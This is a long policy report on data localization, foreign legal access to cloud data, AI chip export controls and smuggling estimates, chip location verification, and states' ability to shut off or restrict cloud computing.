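The 16% increase has little effect on total costs because data management is a small part of what most businesses spend. In the model, local storage raises total costs by between 0.02% in the food industry and 0.39% in machinery and transport equipment. Transfer bans are much more expensive because they also make it harder to sell abroad. Based on how trade varies with an index of digital restrictions, OECD/WTO estimated that tightening the rules on data transfers raised export costs by 1.6% for computer equipment and 23%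 for some business services.

| If every country did this | Change in world output |
|---|---|
| Removed its existing localization rules | +0.18% |
| Required a local copy in all sectors | Less than −0.1% |
| Required local storage and banned transfers in finance, telecoms and computer services | −0.5% |
| Did the same in all sectors | About −4.5% |

The ranking is more believable than the numbers. OECD/WTO describes its scenarios as hypothetical, not as precise measurements. The larger estimated losses depend on assuming that countries with stricter digital rules trade less because of those rules, and that a total ban does no more damage than requiring officials to approve each transfer. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate the cost of rules they dislike. The 0.18% gain is small partly because the model counts the full benefit of removing localization only in countries that don't also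 require case-by-case approval of transfers.

Still, keeping a local copy of data probably does little economic harm by itself, and a copy may be all a government needs if it wants police access. Stopping the data from leaving the country as well is the expensive part, and a government would do that mainly to keep the data from other states.

### A server in France and a judge in America

Storing data abroad once protected it from American courts. In 2013 US prosecutors used a warrant to demand emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the warrant didn't extend to Ireland. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which extended such warrants to data stored abroad.

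Under the act, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the server is. *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Richard, 2025), a French Senate report, notes that this includes data held by American companies' foreign subsidiaries. To obtain the content of communications, investigators must show a judge good reason to expect evidence of a crime and get a warrant. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US intelligence agencies collect foreigners' data from American providers without an individual warrant.

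Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate on 10 June 2025 shows that a server's location now does little to keep data from a foreign government. Pierre Lagarde, Microsoft's technical director for the public sector, said that European customers' data had stayed in the EU since January under a contractual guarantee, even during processing. A senator then asked Anton Carniaux, the company's legal director in France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French approval. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports his answer as "No, I cannot guarantee it."

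Carniaux added that no European company had been affected in recent years. In May 2026 Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, told a National Assembly inquiry that Microsoft had never disclosed data from a European public administration, but that there had been one case involving a private company in three years (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). The accounts may differ because that case came after Carniaux testified, or because the two were counting different things.

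Very few disclosures are known, and de Bilbao stressed that Microsoft challenges requests in court. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, was sceptical. He said the CLOUD Act and FISA would serve no purpose if American agencies got so little. Outsiders cannot settle the question because US rules limit what companies may publish about FISA requests. Google's representative said his company could report only broad ranges, such as 0 to 500.

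Under Article 48 of the EU's data protection regulation, a foreign court order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. A US judge can therefore order an American company to disclose data, and a European regulator may punish the company for complying. The inquiry asked three times what Microsoft and Amazon would do once their appeals had run out, and neither gave a yes-or-no answer. Google's representative said the company follows judges' orders in every country where it operates.

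### Holding the keys

The cloud companies' main reply is that they can't disclose data they can't read. If a customer encrypts its files and keeps the key on its own equipment, a US court can obtain only scrambled data from Microsoft. De Bilbao said that such technical barriers, together with legal limits on requests and Microsoft's contractual promise to contest requests, made the chance of a disclosure practically nil.

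Encryption works well for stored data but less well for anything else. A program usually has to decrypt data to search it or calculate with it, so the provider's machines need access to the key while they work. "Confidential computing" reduces this risk by decrypting the data only inside a sealed-off part of the processor that the cloud operator is not supposed to be able to read, but the customer then has to trust the processor's design. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, considers encryption insufficient protection against foreign laws, mainly because customers usually keep their keys in the cloud too. The CLOUD Act also covers records about a customer, such as account details, which encrypting the files doesn't hide. Encryption also doesn't stop a provider from suspending the service.

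### Owning the cloud

France's preferred remedy is to have a company outside American control run the service. ANSSI's SecNumCloud qualification requires strong security and protection from non-European laws. Since 2023, French government policy has required this qualification when state bodies put especially sensitive data in a commercial cloud. Google's representative acknowledged that his company could never qualify because it is American.

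American technology can still qualify if somebody else operates it. Thales, a French defence company, controls S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software and obtained the qualification in December 2025. Google has an observer's seat and no vote. Orange and Capgemini set up Bleu on the same principle with Microsoft's technology. Amazon, by contrast, owns its European Sovereign Cloud, launched in January 2026, although the service is separate from its other data centres and has European staff. The CLOUD Act covers American companies' subsidiaries, so European staff and servers alone don't remove the legal exposure.

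Local ownership also leaves gaps in the state's control. Microsoft told the Senate that a break in the technological link with the United States would affect Bleu, which presumably needs updates from Microsoft. Richard's report also says that the CLOUD Act can apply to non-American companies with American customers, so a French provider that expands into the United States may lose some of its protection.

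Qualified services also cost 25–40% more than the same provider's ordinary ones, according to French auditors cited by Richard. In December 2025 a Senate committee backed extending the requirement to local authorities, but only for sensitive data and from 2030, with an exemption for towns with fewer than 30,000 people. France got a similar test into a 2023 draft of an EU-wide security certificate. Germany then backed away after Amazon announced a large investment in a "sovereign" cloud there, and by April 2024 the draft no longer included the test.

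Some buyers now avoid American technology companies altogether. The Health Data Hub, which gathers French patients' records for research, had used Microsoft's cloud since 2019. In 2026 it chose the French provider Scaleway, according to testimony in another *Compte rendu* of the Assemblée nationale.

### When the data stays, the model has to come

Requirements to run AI inside a country seem to come mostly from general data rules like these, rather than from laws about AI. For example, Russia's ban on first recording Russians' personal data in a foreign database applies to chatbots that collect such data. The ban doesn't require the model to run in Russia, so if Lidings is right about later transfers, the developer could store the conversation in Russia and still compute the answer abroad.

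France's rule for sensitive state data is more demanding in practice. A ministry that must keep such data in a qualified cloud can't send it to a chatbot company's ordinary servers, so it needs a model that runs inside that cloud. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so running one there is mostly a matter of installing a file. A closed model can run there only if its developer agrees to put the weights on someone else's machines. In both cases the cloud also needs enough AI chips to run the model, which a data law can't supply.

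## How far can a state control who gets AI chips?

The United States has kept Chinese companies from getting nearly as many AI chips as they would buy in an open market, but many chips still reach China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of all the AI compute in the country. The true number could plausibly be less than half or more than twice this estimate.

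Few governments could even attempt such a ban. The American ban depends on a supply chain in which a handful of companies carry out each step, and nearly all of them use some American technology.

### Where the supply chain narrows

Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. TSMC uses lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon wafers with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns.

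The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A factory then mounts the processor and memory together on one base, a step called advanced packaging. This is another bottleneck, and TSMC does much of it too. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that fabrication, packaging and memory have all struggled to keep up with demand. The shortage reduces what the United States loses from an export ban, since Nvidia can probably sell elsewhere the chips it can't sell to China.

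Most of these factories are outside the United States, but American companies supply much of the equipment in them. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA among the key equipment makers, along with Cymer, a California company that makes light sources for lithography. The Dutch company ASML owns Cymer, so even its lithography machines contain American parts. CSIS describes how the US government first restricted sales of chips to China, then sales of the machines that make chips, and finally sales of components for building those machines.

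### How American rules reach a Taiwanese chip

US export law normally covers goods that leave the United States or contain enough American parts. The foreign direct product rule extends it to some goods made entirely abroad. A chip made in Taiwan falls under US rules if it, or essential equipment in the plant that made it, is the direct product of certain American technology or software. For advanced chips, the rule also depends on how powerful the chip is and where it is going. Since every leading chip factory uses American tools, TSMC needs US permission to make a powerful AI chip for a customer in China.

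A foreign company that ignores the rule risks fines, prosecution and the loss of American tools and software, without which it could hardly stay in business. This dependence gives the United States much more power over a factory in Taiwan than its laws alone would.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules. *Export Controls*, a report from Congress's audit office (GAO), lists one main rule on advanced chips in 2022 and two more in 2023. The policy has since changed direction several times.

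| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence required to send China powerful AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits that cover more chips, and more destinations |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory; wider foreign direct product rule |
| January 2025 | "AI Diffusion Rule" requires a licence for advanced chips worldwide |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits |
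| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, though China then restricted imports |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of licences for the H200 and similar chips |
| May 2026 | Guidance that Chinese-owned companies abroad still need a licence |

CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* calls the December 2024 package a "bombshell", partly because it expanded the foreign direct product rule so much. The package's memory controls hurt Chinese chipmakers in particular, because a processor without fast memory spends much of its time waiting for data.

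### The H200 and the new limits

The rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main limit since October 2023 has been 4,800. Nvidia's H20, at about 2,400, was well below that, and China imported almost $18 billion worth before the United States restricted it too.

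Under the January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers licence applications for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It previously refused these applications by default. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, falls just below the limit, while Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, exceeds it. President Trump had announced the change in December 2025, with a quarter of the sales proceeds going to the US government. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that controlled sales of Nvidia's H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

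Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the conditions. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely. The exporter must show that American customers won't have to wait longer for their orders. Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States.

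That last condition could still let many chips through. A company that had sold a million H200s at home could send China up to 500,000, equal to about three quarters of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling through 2025. But few seem likely to arrive. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

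The relaxation applies only to chips that go directly from the United States to China or Macau. BIS still presumes that it will refuse licences to re-export them to China from a third country. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, explain why BIS also had to clarify its rules for Chinese companies abroad. A 2023 rule already required a licence to sell these companies advanced chips anywhere in the world, and the Diffusion Rule moved that requirement to a different part of the regulations. When BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did. A Malaysian data centre company with a Chinese parent therefore needs a licence to buy an H100, though BIS told genuine data centre operators that they could keep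 using the chips they already had.

### Counting chips that nobody declares

A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI therefore made two estimates of total chip smuggling, one from evidence of diversion and one from evidence of resale.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI compiled indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 in which chips had allegedly gone to China or disappeared. These cases involved about 157,000 chips. Many were newer models, each counting as more than one H100, so the total is about 282,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI rounds to nearly 300,000.

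About 89% of that compute comes from two cases. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. According to the indictment, most of the servers went to China, but it specifies only $510 million worth that arrived. The other case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites when it took inventory. Epoch AI counts the 50,000 missing chips as 111,000 H100-equivalents.

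Missing chips aren't necessarily in China. *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that the US Department of Justice is leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Nvidia's chief executive said in his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating.

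Epoch AI then ran a simulation that repeatedly drew a random value for each unknown and recorded the range of results. The most important unknown was the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI guessed was 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. At that rate, 282,000 detected H100-equivalents would imply about 1.1 million in total. But the simulation also allowed for false reports and for chips that never reached China, including the possibility that Megaspeed had diverted none. Its median estimate for diverted chips was about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure lay between 180,000 and 1.6 million.

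For its resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by how many chips each sold. For 2024, it assumed 38–150 sellers, each usually handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for much larger sellers during the H20 ban of April to July 2025, when, according to the Financial Times, more than $1 billion worth of smuggled AI chips reached China. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, and raised the total to include the rest. This gave a median of about 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

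The published figure of 660,000 comes from averaging random draws from the two estimates, with more weight given to the diversion estimate. Its 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### How much weight the estimate can bear

The combined median is close to the resale figure, even though the diversion estimate has more weight, because both estimates include a small chance of very large numbers and averaging the draws moves the median up. The averaging also treats the two estimates as independent, which narrows the range. But some cases appear in both, and some of the servers that journalists found on sale in China may be the same ones that prosecutors traced from Supermicro. The real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

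Earlier estimates roughly agree, as Epoch AI's comparison shows. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from another Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extended that estimate through 2025.

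| Median estimate | Chips, 2024 | H100-equivalents, 2024 | H100-equivalents, through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | About 140,000 | 103,000 | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | – | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 663,000 |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS. The estimates differ mainly in which type of chip was smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell, which have far more processing power than an H100.

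According to Epoch AI, smuggled compute tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The H20 ban probably contributed, because it removed the most powerful chip that Chinese companies could buy legally. The trend since then is less clear. Investigators have disrupted several large operations, but prosecutors are still bringing new cases. In October 2026, authorities arrested the owner of a California server business over more than $300 million worth of servers allegedly sent to China.

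### A bad leak or a large shortfall

Those who argue that the controls have failed point first to how much of China's compute was smuggled. The median estimate is about a third, and the top of the range is more than half. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China had been trained on Chinese chips, so foreign chips matter a great deal.

Enforcement has also been weak. CNAS calculated that the smugglers in three reported cases probably made $140 million in profit, more than twice the $55 million that BIS spent on export enforcement in a year. With profits that large and so few inspectors, smugglers have little reason to fear BIS. The White House has since asked for $450 million for BIS as a whole in the 2027 budget year, up from $191 million in 2025.

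The same estimates can support the opposite view. If the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, the world had roughly 22 million. According to Epoch AI's figures, China had about 1.2 million from legal imports and its own factories. The smuggled chips bring its total to about 1.9 million, less than 9% of the world's. The smuggled compute was about as much as a single American AI company, xAI, had at the time.

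Chinese production hasn't filled the gap. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He was defending the export controls, so he had a reason to choose a low estimate, but Epoch AI's figures also imply low Chinese output. Of the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that China got legally or made itself, H20s account for about 220,000. The remaining million or so include all other legal imports as well as China's own chips. Unless Chinese companies exported a lot of chips, they had therefore made less than 5% of the world's AI compute. Nearly all the rest, around 21 million H100-equivalents, came from American designers such as Nvidia, Google and AMD.

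Huawei's output is low partly because of the equipment controls. Its main manufacturer, the Chinese company SMIC, has no EUV machines, so it has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and spoils more chips. TSMC also made some of the processors in Huawei's chips, and US authorities have investigated how that happened.

Estimating what share of the chips leaks through requires knowing how much compute China would have had without the controls. Suppose it would have had a fifth of the world's total, or 4.4 million H100-equivalents. The controls then had to keep out about 3.2 million, and an estimated 660,000 were smuggled in anyway, so the leakage was about 21%. If China would have had only a tenth, the controls had to keep out about a million, and the same amount of smuggling puts the leakage at 66%. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth,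 so people can accept the same smuggling estimate and still disagree about whether the policy works.

Smuggled chips are also less useful than legal ones. Epoch AI notes that they can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and buyers presumably can't count on Nvidia to repair them. Many sellers deal in batches of a few dozen or a few hundred chips, which is enough to run a model for customers but far too few to train a leading one. But the largest schemes aren't limited to such small batches, and they account for most of the known smuggled compute.

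The controls seem to have left China with much less compute than it would otherwise have, without cutting it off from advanced chips. They do more to slow its largest projects than to stop any one company from getting a few hundred good chips. How much the controls delay Chinese AI also depends on how fast developers learn to do more with less compute.

### Timing a chip's reply

Investigators usually learn of diversion through shipping and payment records, months or years after the chips have gone. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls assume somebody can detect when a chip moves to another country, but provide no way to do so. The chip itself could help detect such moves.

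*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how a chip's location could be checked remotely. Each advanced chip contains a unique cryptographic key. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a fresh message, the chip signs and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The signature proves which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 kilometres of distance.

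If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds.

A slow reply could mean that the chip is far away, or that it is nearby on a congested network. The test can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it can't locate a missing one.

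Ordinary delays also weaken the test, because the tester has to accept fairly slow replies or honest owners will keep failing. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) calculated in *5G CATS* that each extra millisecond of tolerance lets a dishonest owner hide a chip about 100 kilometres farther away. In their simulations of an ordinary 5G connection, honest replies varied by about 39 milliseconds, enough to hide a chip almost 4,000 kilometres away. With a low-latency radio built into the chip's package, the variation fell to 2.6 milliseconds, or about 260 kilometres. Nobody has built such a chip yet, and the simulation had only one device on the network.

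Avellar and Grunewald rate delay-based checks as highly effective, even though smugglers can sometimes defeat them, because the checks make smuggling harder and more expensive. They estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year, which is very little compared with Nvidia's profits. Engineers have already shown that a basic version works on H100s.

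Delay tests don't work on a chip that is in a crate or switched off, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest combining them with other checks. For example, BIS could pick chips at random and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy. An owner whose chips were in another country would struggle to meet the deadline.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. It checks where a chip is using server information and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The tool was optional for customers until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would require it for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States.

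Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if they were all Blackwells, they would provide only about 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Rajaraman and colleagues also see a weakness in such tools, because the chip's owner controls the software and can disable or remove it. Making the software compulsory helps, because a chip that stops reporting can then trigger an inspection.

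Three days after the announcement, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He also acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The department would have about four options, including timing a chip's replies and periodic inspection. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. The law could therefore be strict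 or quite weak, depending on what the department chooses.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Congressman Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private that they could track the chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. But Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

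In early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had endorsed a group of chip bills. The chair's approval was the last the measures needed before going into the package, according to Faisal, but Congress had not yet voted on it.

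The group also includes the AI OVERWATCH Act, which had been in the Senate's version of the defence bill since July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. A third bill, the MATCH Act, would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron and give allied governments 150 days to align their rules.

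Even perfect location checks would show only where a chip is, not who is using it or for what. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own calculations reliably would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. Until then, a chip in Singapore can pass every location test while a customer in China uses it over the internet, a practice the United States restricted only in November 2026.

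## Who can switch off or restrict computing in the cloud?

Suppose an American company rents some of the Nvidia chips in its Malaysian data centre to a customer in Shanghai. Malaysia can cut off the electricity or send in the police. The United States can give orders to the company because it is American, and can also attach conditions to the chips that would apply even if the company were Malaysian.

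There seems to be no public record of a government stopping AI computing by cutting the power or seizing the machines. Cloud companies, however, have cut customers off within days of new sanctions. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent a lot of computing to Chinese companies.

### Where the cloud keeps its AI chips

A state can only unplug computers on its own territory, and few states have many AI chips on theirs. For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins took a census of six big cloud providers: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. These companies group their data centres into "regions", each named after a nearby city, and customers must choose one. In October 2023 the researchers checked the providers' websites for which Nvidia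 chips customers could rent in each region. They looked mainly for the V100 from 2017, the A100 from 2020 and the H100, then the best available.

| | Cloud regions | With AI chips | With H100s | With A100s | With V100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 22 | 8 | 18 | 17 |
| China | 36 | 27 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| 37 other countries and territories | 124 | 52 | 1 | 21 | 45 |

Besides the United States and China, 15 places had A100 or H100 chips, which are suitable for training models. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call these places the "Compute North". A government there could, for example, demand an audit of a developer's data before a training run starts. Another 13 countries, the "Compute South", had only V100s, which can run a finished model but are slow at training one. Their governments could decide which models run on local machines but would have little influence over how developers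 make them. Everywhere else, including all the world's poorer countries, is the "Compute Desert".

The census counts regions, so a region with a few dozen H100s counts as much as one with ten thousand. None of the ten experts interviewed for the census, three of them from the cloud companies, would or could say how many chips there were. The census also leaves out private clusters, government supercomputers and Google's own AI chips. Finland falls in the Desert even though it hosts LUMI, a European supercomputer with 11,912 AMD processors.

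The map is also three years old, and some of the countries that ranked lowest have moved up quickly since then. Indonesia had only V100s in 2023. By November 2025, a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's far more powerful Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre (Tan, 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*). The big American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The United Arab Emirates had no AI chips in the census, but OpenAI and its partners have since started building a huge campus in Abu Dhabi.

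More states therefore have computing they could switch off than in 2023, but the largest clusters are still in very few places. Oracle's campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, is due to hold the equivalent of more than 300,000 Nvidia B300 chips, or around 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken about the same amount of computing power into China by the end of 2025.

### Unplugging a data centre

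Cutting off the electricity is the fastest way to restrict a data centre. A utility can disconnect a building in minutes, but a large data centre has batteries and diesel generators, often with enough fuel for a day or more, and some AI sites have their own gas turbines. To stop the computing, the state may also have to block fuel supplies or send someone inside. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires very large new electricity users to accept disconnection when the grid is short of power. The law is meant to prevent blackouts, but the same equipment could be used to disconnect a data centre for other reasons.

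Withholding permits works more slowly and mainly affects computing that doesn't exist yet. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much power and land, but existing ones kept running. Approvals started again in 2022.

With a court's permission, police can seize all of a data centre's servers at once. In September 2019 hundreds of German officers raided CyberBunker, a data centre in a former military bunker that hosted criminal marketplaces, and seized its servers. The raid was quick, but investigators had spent years preparing the case. Ordinary prosecutors can't skip much of this preparation, but a government that declared an emergency presumably could.

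China's campaign against bitcoin mining is the nearest thing to a national shutdown of computing. Bitcoin miners fill warehouses with specialized computers that compete for new coins. Beijing announced the crackdown in May 2021, and in June Sichuan province told power companies to disconnect the mines. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's mining power fell from 44% in May to zero in July. By September it was back above 20%, apparently because many miners had hidden their location or reopened quietly. Others shipped their machines to Kazakhstan or the United States, and by the end of the year the world was doing as much mining as before.

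An AI cluster with tens of thousands of chips would be much harder to hide than a bitcoin mine in a shed, but its operator may be able to move the work elsewhere. A company that serves a chatbot from several countries can redirect users' questions if one country shuts down its data centres. A training run saves its progress at intervals, so a developer with a recent copy of that file and enough spare chips elsewhere might lose only a few hours or days of work. Finding the spare chips is the difficult part, because a small developer may have none and nobody keeps a second data centre the size of Abilene idle.

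Choosing what to stop is even harder for a host state. Hundreds of customers can share a data centre, so cutting its power to stop one training run could also take a hospital's records offline. To stop only the training run, the state has to know who is using which machines, and most states have never asked. Norway is an exception. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that it now requires data centre operators to register and give basic details of their capacity and workloads.

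### When the company's own government objects

A cloud company knows who its customers are and can cut off one account without affecting the others. Its home government can therefore restrict computing more selectively than the government of the country hosting the data centre. For most of the world's AI computing, that home government is the United States government. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026), the main American cloud providers account for about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. AI developers depend on the same companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Google and Amazon as Anthropic's.

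The CLOUD Act lets American courts demand data from these companies, but sanctions are the usual way to make them withdraw a service. Once the US government puts someone on its sanctions list, an American company generally can't provide services to that person without a licence. The company works out for itself what the law requires, without needing an order to close a particular account. Because the penalties are severe, it has a reason to err on the strict side.

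Outsiders can't always tell who decided to cut off a service. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped or suspended its services to the court, but said it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection.

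Microsoft's denial and AP's report can both be true, because the denial is about the court as an institution and the report is about one man's account. Either Microsoft disabled the account, or the court did, perhaps to keep its other staff connected. The public statements don't show which. In either case, an official in the Netherlands lost his email because of a decision in Washington, without any order from a Dutch authority. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package backed by the German government.

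Nayara Energy is a clearer case. It runs a large oil refinery in western India and is 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. The EU imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025, and four days later its staff lost access to their Microsoft email, meetings and stored files. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the service by 30 July, before the court ruled.

Nayara pointed out that neither American nor Indian law had required Microsoft to cut off its service. The sanctions were European, and the EU presumably had leverage over Microsoft because the company does so much business in Europe. So a state can get a customer disconnected even if it neither hosts the computing nor is home to the company. An Indian court could hear the complaint within days, which may be why the service came back so quickly.

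Neither case involved AI computing. In September 2025, however, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI tools used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft made the decision itself, and the cutoff was narrow, since the rest of the ministry kept its services. It was also easy to escape. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first report. A customer under American sanctions would find it harder to move, because Amazon and Google have to obey the sanctions too.

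### Renting what you can't buy

For years, American chip rules barred a Chinese company from buying an advanced Nvidia chip without a licence but let it rent the same chip by the hour. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to BIS's 2009 opinion that providing computing power over a network wasn't an export. BIS confirmed that view in 2014, when hardly anyone was renting chips to train language models.

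Chinese companies made good use of it. Besides INF Tech's chips in Indonesia, Tan describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s through a Japanese provider. Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. All of this was legal, and would also have been legal in a data centre in Virginia. Tan suspects that Chinese companies preferred Southeast Asia because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily in the United States.

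King tried to estimate how much computing Chinese customers rent in total. For the upper bound, she started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022 and subtracted the chips that went to China or to companies with no cloud business, leaving about 16 million. She then subtracted the computing set aside for the leading American AI developers, which left 11 million, and the chips of other buyers that don't rent them out, which left about 9 million. For the lower bound, she added up the Chinese rentals that journalists and companies had reported and got 670,000 H100-equivalents.

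The upper bound counts every chip that anyone could rent, so it would be right only if China rented all of them. King thinks the true number is closer to 670,000, if the press reports are accurate. She also cites a simulation by ChinaTalk analysts that gave about 1 million.

King says that renting even a modest amount of computing could raise China's AI computing by more than 60%, and that renting the amount ChinaTalk gives would raise it by at least 80%. Those percentages imply that China owns only 1.1 to 1.25 million H100-equivalents, which is about what it has from legal imports and its own factories. If Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is included, China owns about 1.9 million, and renting would raise its computing by 35% using King's lower figure or 53% using ChinaTalk's.

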